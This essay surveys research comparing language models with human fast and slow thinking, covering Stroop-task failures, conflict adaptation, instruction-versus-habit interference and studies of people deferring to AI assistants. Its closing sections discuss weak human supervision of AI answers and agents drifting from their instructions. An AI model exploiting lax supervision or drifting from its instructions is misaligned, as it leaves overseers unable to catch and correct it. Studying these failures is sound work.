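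His explanation would also weaken if the effects differed greatly in size. He mentions that sentences with several clauses nested inside one another are hard for models as well as people, but GPT-2's probabilities don't predict how much such sentences slow readers down. Potemkin failures would also count against his explanation if researchers found them often in current models and rarely in people. The orbit experiments already cast doubt on it, because networks that were all trained to predict represented different things depending on how much of the past they received as input.

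Even if Sripada is right, it wouldn't follow that models understand what people understand. Students in McCloskey's study drew the ball on a curved path, and a system with similar intuitions would make the same mistake.

### Changing the conditions

A more direct way to test for understanding is to change the conditions of a problem and see whether the answer changes when it should. Suppose Illinois moves its whole state government to Peoria. Where should people then go to protest outside the governor's office? Someone who only associates Illinois with Springfield will give the wrong city. If Chicago doubles in size instead, the answer should still be Springfield. A good test includes both kinds of change, since otherwise a system could pass by always changing its answer or never changing it.

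Models have often failed such tests on familiar material, as when Fascendini's group removed the trick from popular riddles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) made small changes to well-known puzzles and found that eleven leading models rarely adjusted their reasoning. But ChatGPT-4 solved most of Hagendorff's newly written puzzles without writing out any steps, so its quick answers carried over to new numbers and settings. How well a model does depends on what changes and by how much.

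A model can pass the test if its training data included the altered problem, so researchers have to keep inventing new alterations. A model may also fail because of how the question is presented, just as people misjudged the path of a ball in a drawing but not the path of water from a hose. Testing people on the same changes also helps, since removing the trick from the riddles improved people's answers but made the models' answers worse.

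Whether an answer is intuitive makes no difference to the test, because "intuitive" describes how the answer came about and leaves open whether it rests on understanding. An immediate answer of "Peoria" is some evidence that the model knows what a capital is, while "Springfield" is some evidence that it doesn't, even if the model reasoned for a page first.

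## What does the comparison show about control?

People can hold back a gut response. For example, someone asked for the capital of Illinois might think of Chicago but answer "Springfield". Rosenbacke and his co-authors, who compare language models to System 1, say the models have no such mechanism for correcting themselves.

A wrong first response can be corrected at several points before anyone acts on it. A network might favour "Chicago" in its middle layers but "Springfield" by the last one, as OLMo-2 13B did, so the wrong city never appears in the text. A model might correct the error while writing out its reasoning, before it answers. Or it might answer "Chicago" and the reader might notice the mistake. A system could do well at one of these points and badly at another, so each needs its own evidence.

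### Naming the ink and ignoring the word

Psychologists have studied this kind of control since the 1930s with the Stroop task. People see colour words printed in coloured ink, such as RED in blue, and have to name the ink colour. Reading is so well practised that "red" tends to come to mind first. People slow down when the word and the ink conflict, but they seldom give the wrong answer. Researchers call tests like this conflict tasks.

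Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave the task to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models received images of lists of up to 40 words and had to either read the words or name the ink colours. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones had replaced them by the time *PNAS Nexus* published the final paper in June 2026.

When every word conflicted with its ink colour, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly on lists of five words, 57% on lists of ten and 15% on lists of 40, according to the press release *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on long lists, with 76% correct on 20 words, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, and 24% on 40. On lists that mixed matching and conflicting words, accuracy on the conflicting ones dropped to nearly zero. People stay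 about 95% accurate, even in tests that last up to an hour.

The models made almost no mistakes with rows of coloured Xs, so they could identify the colours and keep their place in the list. On the long lists of conflicting words, they went back to reading the words instead of naming the colours.

In one conversation, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten colour words shown in conflicting colours, without instructions. It recognised the Stroop task and tried to name the colours but got three wrong, so knowing what the task required was evidently not enough to do it correctly.

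GPT-4o did not keep its 91% score on long lists, as it would have if every word carried the same risk of a mistake. This may be partly because the model's input includes the tokens it has already written. Once it has written "red" for RED printed in blue, its input contains an example of reading the word, and later tokens may follow that example. If so, mistakes should come in runs after the first one, which researchers could check.

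### The case for a missing part

Suketu Patel, a doctoral student at the City University of New York, and his colleagues argue instead that transformers have no equivalent of the brain's executive control, which enforces a goal when responses compete. In *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026), Patel says that attention in a transformer can put only a "soft constraint" on reading, whereas executive control would impose a hard one.

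Attention is soft because a head gives every position a weight through the softmax function, which never produces an exact zero. A simplified example with invented scores shows why that might matter more on a long list. Suppose that a head gives the right colour a score of 4 and each printed word a score of 1:

weight on the colour = e⁴ / (e⁴ + number of words × e¹)

With five words, the colour gets 80% of the weight. With 40, it gets 33%, because the small weights on the other words add up. But if training raised the colour's score to 8, it would get 96% of the weight even with 40 words, so a soft constraint can be strong enough in practice.

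Patel accepts something close to this. He told Dolan that his group does not claim language models can't do the task, and that more training data would probably let them handle longer lists. He thinks the extra training would give them control over only that task, whereas people have a general ability that doesn't need heavy training for each task.

In September 2025, the group ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and TechRadar reports that these did only slightly better. The results show that the weakness continued past one generation of models, but all three models are now more than a year old, so the results don't show that it persists today.

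### One conflict at a time

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested many more models on an easier version of the task. They gave 54 open models one item at a time, each a colour word with a written colour label in place of ink. Fifty-one answered without a chain of thought.

| | Word and colour match | Word and colour conflict | Answered with the conflicting word |
|---|---|---|---|
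| Models | 92.6% correct | 55.5% correct | 37.6% |
| People | 97.6% correct | 92.5% correct | 4.2% |

The conflict lowered the models' scores by 37 percentage points and people's by 5. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the drop was only about 4 points larger than people's. With so few models, the margin of error on that difference runs from 3 points smaller to 14 points larger. Across all the models, Hou and colleagues found no reliable trend between model size and the drop.

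The human figures come from an earlier study with coloured ink and limited time, so the change of format may explain part of the gap. But the nine large models did better than people on another test in the same set, which required responding to one colour and withholding a response to another. None of these models ever responded when it should have held back, while people did so 21% of the time. However, only the people had to act quickly.

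Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a clearer effect of model size in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*. They tested 47 models that take images as well as text. Besides the Stroop task, they used photographs with misleading labels, such as a tennis racket marked "skateboard". Average accuracy fell from 85% to 57% when the two sources of information conflicted. On the simpler Stroop-like tasks, small models lost a lot of accuracy and large ones hardly any. "Computation" in the title means the number of parameters, so the study doesn't show what happens when the same model uses more computation on a problem.

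Wang and colleagues also made harder versions with a second conflict in each item. Small models guessed on all of these. Large models did better than chance when everything matched but worse than chance when it conflicted, which means the misleading information biased their answers. People go through a similar sequence when they have to answer at set moments. They can only guess in the first 200 milliseconds, tend to follow the misleading cue in the next 200, and answer correctly after that. The large models never reached the last stage on the harder versions.

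Using a larger model is only loosely like giving a person longer to look at an item. A person can take another half-second over a hard item, but a model can't add parameters to itself. Larger models may also have been trained better, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of size.

### Does one conflict prepare a model for the next?

People name the ink color of a conflicting word more easily if the previous word also conflicted. This effect is called conflict adaptation, and a common explanation is that the first conflict prompts the brain to apply more control.

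In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Xiaoyang Hu (2025) looked for the same effect in 13 open models. Each image contained two colour words, and the models had to name both ink colours. Twelve models gave the right answer for a conflicting second word a higher probability if the first word had conflicted too. The exception, Qwen2.5 VL 72B, made no mistakes, so the test may have been too easy for it.

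Hu points out that a conflicting word may make the task clearer. If RED appears in red, the answer "red" could come from reading the word or naming the ink, but if RED appears in blue, only naming the ink gives "blue". After a conflicting first word, the model has an unambiguous example in its input, which could help it with the second word without anything like a rise in control.

Hu also looked inside a small model, InternVL 3.5 4B, and found a group of features that were more active when one conflict followed another. Switching them off had these effects on mistakes about a conflicting second word:

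| First word | Mistakes before | Mistakes after |
|---|---|---|
| Matched its ink | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Conflicted with its ink | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Accuracy on matching words barely changed, so the features seem to matter mostly when there is a conflict. They were also active in many unrelated texts, which suggests a general role. But the damaged model sometimes wrote "ink" instead of a colour, a mistake it had never made before, so the change may have disrupted more than control.

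InternVL's developers designed no part of it for executive control, yet training produced features that help it resist interference from the printed word. This is a problem for a strict version of the architectural argument. Wang and colleagues make the same point about their 47 large models, which lack the hand-built units that older computer models of the Stroop task used to specify which task to do.

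Both sides may be right about what they measured. Hu used two words and Hou's group used one, while Patel's models broke down on ten or more. The abstract of the *PNAS Nexus* paper, which Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reproduces, mentions a failure to increase control as interference rises. A transformer can clearly override a practised response, at least briefly, but we don't yet know whether larger models can keep doing so for 40 words. The obvious way to find out would be to test current models on long lists with reasoning and code switched off.

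### Reading while doing sums

People also lose control when they have too much to do. The experiments on belief bias found that people rely more on what is plausible when they have to do a second task at the same time. Emura and Sugawara (2026) tried to overload models in the same way in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*.

The researchers used sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and asked whether the bartender blended the cocktail. The right answer is no, though yes is more plausible. In the dual task, they put sums between the words, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =", and the model had to solve them as well as answer the question. In another condition, the model could ignore the sums. Comparing the two conditions shows whether a drop in accuracy comes from solving the sums or only from their presence in the text.

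In GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, solving the sums widened the gap between plausible and implausible sentences, although the two reasoning models still got nearly everything right. In the other four models, most of the drop in performance came from the mere presence of the sums, and solving them made no clear difference. Among the 14 people with usable results, the gap was 2.5 percentage points for plain sentences, 3.5 with sums to ignore and 6.4 with sums to solve, but 14 people are too few for firm conclusions.

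It isn't obvious what "load" means for a language model. Doing sums takes up working memory that a person needs for the sentence, while a model still has the whole sentence in its input after the sums. GPT-4o's result resembles the human one, but it may have a different cause.

### Deciding to think longer

To do more work on a question, a model has to write more tokens or use a tool. In its "Thinking" mode, GPT-5 wrote a program to identify the colours and solved the Stroop task perfectly.

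Patel regards that as a way of avoiding the test. He says people can cheat too, by blurring their vision so they can't read the words. He is right if the aim is to measure how well a system suppresses reading, but the method is fine for someone who just wants a list of the colours.

Knowing when a quick answer isn't good enough is harder. Patel told Dolan that some models were inconsistent about using code, so a model with a reliable method didn't always choose it. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) found that models usually beat people on working memory tests but had trouble suppressing automatic responses. They also found that reasoning models often failed to make up for this fully.

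To decide well, a model would need some sign that its first answer might be wrong. Hou and colleagues asked their models two-choice general knowledge questions and measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Their measure is the chance that a random right answer gets more confidence than a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.71. In 41 models where the researchers could compare both, the models' stated confidence scored 0.57, while the probabilities of their answer tokens scored 0.76.

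The token probabilities therefore contained a warning sign that the models' statements mostly did not reflect. In another task, Hou's group let 54 models place a high or low bet on each answer, and 37 always bet the same amount. Gemma 3 27B was right 87% of the time and always bet low. Much of this uniformity came from a preference for one answer label, so the bets are little evidence of confidence. They do show that a model can have a usable signal of doubt without acting on it. Software outside the model could read the token probabilities and trigger more reasoning when they are close.

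### Habits in the weights, instructions in the input

A network trained only to predict the next token still has to override its habits at times, because texts often depart from what is usual. For example, Illinois may move its capital to Peoria on the first page of a novel. To predict the rest of the novel, the network has to let that page outweigh what it has learned about Springfield being the capital.

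The philosopher Chandra Sripada, who calls language models our cognitive cousins, thinks their version of fast and slow thinking comes from next-word training. Sutton reports in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind* that Sripada distinguishes a model's automatic processing from its ability to draw on the context in its prompt. Sripada had assumed that evolution hard-wired this division into people, and he found it "shocking" that training produced something similar in models.

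Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured how a glossary in the prompt competes with habit. One prompt has a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest", followed by a request for a word related to "doctor". The glossary favours "forest", while habit favours "hospital". In a comparison prompt, the glossary gives the same definition to "class", a word with no strong tie to hospitals.

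A small Gemma model followed the glossary both times. With "class", it gave "forest" about 19 million times the probability of "hospital". With "doctor", the ratio was about 3,000, so the old meaning still had an effect, though the answer wouldn't show it. Wang found such interference in all 11 models tested, with less in larger models and in post-trained ones.

Wang then tested five small models on words redefined as their opposites, copying internal activity from the comparison prompts into the conflicting ones. Some of these changes made the habitual answer less likely but didn't restore the model's preference for the instructed one. That preference returned only when the activity for the new meaning also stayed strong. At least in these cases, control depended on supporting the right answer as well as suppressing the wrong one.

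*Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) connects the same division to how people learn. Someone learning chess can grasp in a minute how the knight moves, but needs years to develop a feel for positions. A network also learns slowly when training changes its weights. After enough varied training, it can learn a new task quickly from examples in its input, without any change to its weights.

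The researchers tested this with a task in which people sort lines into two categories. If one feature, such as length, decides the category, people learn better when they see all the examples of one category before the other. If length and angle together decide it, they learn better from a mixture. A network that could learn only by changing its weights always did better with the mixture, because training on the second category made it forget the first. A network that could also learn from its input did better with one category at a time when one feature decided the category.

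Psychologists have usually explained these results with two systems, but here one network produced both. However, the researchers deliberately trained it on many simple rules, presented in blocks, so that its quick learning would have the right properties. Their experiments also examined how a network learns a task, not how it holds back a response it already has.

### Habit and control from one objective

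Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, built a model that does hold back habitual responses. It contains two networks that receive the same input. One proposes an action, and the other can replace it. Training adjusts both to maximise a single quantity:

average reward − λ × (complexity of the habit network + departure from habit)

The number λ sets how much simplicity matters compared with reward. Because complexity is costly, the habit network learns only what works most of the time. The control network may depart from it, but each departure also has a cost:

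departure = the sum, over all actions, of p × ln(p / h)

Here p is the probability the control network assigns to an action, and h is the probability the habit network assigns to it. As an invented example, suppose the word is RED and the habit network gives "red" a probability of 0.9 and "blue" 0.1. If the ink is blue and the control network gives "blue" 0.95, the departure is 1.99. If the ink is red and it gives "red" 0.95, the departure is only 0.02. Overriding a habit carries a large penalty, so it is worthwhile only when the reward depends on it.

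When Moskovitz and colleagues trained the model on the Stroop task, the habit network learned to read the word regardless of the ink colour or the instructions, while the control network followed the instructions. The control network departed most from the habit network when the model had to name an ink colour that conflicted with the word, which is also when people are slowest. Given a choice, the model preferred sets of items with fewer conflicts, as people do.

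In a navigation task, switching off the control network made the model head for its most familiar destination instead of the goal. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex make similar mistakes. Simple habits also helped the model learn related tasks faster, which suggests a reason why a brain would have both habits and control.

The comparison doesn't explain how control arises in a language model. Moskovitz's group supplied two networks and penalised the complexity of only one, so they built in part of the division between habit and control. Their training objective was also reward and simplicity rather than next-token prediction. The nearest equivalent in language models is post-training, where developers often reward good answers and penalise a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. That earlier version doesn't run alongside the finished model, so any habits and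 control have to share one set of weights.

### People as the check

Rosenbacke's proposal that human reason should govern language models would work only if people notice when a model is wrong.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this in three experiments with 1,372 people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that participants worked on puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, the source of the bat-and-ball problem, and could consult an AI assistant. The researchers controlled whether the assistant's answers were right.

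According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people consulted the assistant on more than half the puzzles. In the first experiment, those who did so followed right answers over 90% of the time and wrong ones about 80% of the time. The effect on accuracy was large:

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Assistant gave right answers | 71% |
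| No assistant | 46% |
| Assistant gave wrong answers | 31% |

Across all three experiments, people accepted the assistant's wrong answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, according to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Using the assistant also made them more confident, even when it misled them. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using their own judgement.

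Following the assistant wasn't foolish in itself. If it is right in a fraction a of cases and people use it as they did here, they solve on average:

0.71a + 0.31(1 − a) = 0.31 + 0.40a

This is higher than the 46% they scored alone if the assistant is right more than 37.5% of the time. ChatGPT-4 was right far more often than that on Hagendorff's puzzles, so it would be reasonable for a person with no other information to trust it.

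The figures are much worse for supervision. Suppose people consult an assistant on 100 puzzles and it gets four wrong. At the rates in the first experiment, they would catch about one of the mistakes and reject up to ten of the right answers.

Supervision is likely to be hardest where models and people share an intuition. If an assistant says that the ball costs 10 cents, most people have already thought of that answer, so nothing seems wrong. A mistake that people would never make, such as a missing rhyme in a poem, is easier to notice. However, the experiments used short puzzles with unfamiliar consequences, and an accountant who checks figures for a living might do better.

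Paying people to be accurate may not be enough to make them admit when they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a 2026 study, found that participants were less willing to admit this with AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they had a reason to get the answer right.

### What an automatic step leaves open

Each forward pass runs automatically, but thousands of passes can serve the same goal because an instruction can stay in the input for all of them. A system made of automatic passes can therefore have aims, which some people deny. Agents built this way already complete tasks that take skilled people many hours. The long Stroop lists suggest that an instruction can lose its influence as the text grows, which is dangerous because a system that drifts from its instructions may still pursue something else.

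An automatic step can still be hard to predict. A network with fixed weights gives the same distribution for the same input, apart from small numerical differences, but people have to run it to find out what that distribution is. Patel's group knew how transformers work and had seen GPT-4o do well on five words, but they were surprised when it did badly on ten.

A language model can be hard to correct even though it has no will of its own. Clear instructions can fail, as they did with the models that were told to name the ink but read the words instead. Developers can also change a model's internal activity, but the features that Hu switched off were active in many other contexts, and removing them produced a new kind of mistake. Retraining can have side effects too, because the same weights that make a model more likely to answer "Chicago" when asked for the capital of Illinois also help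 it name the state's largest city.
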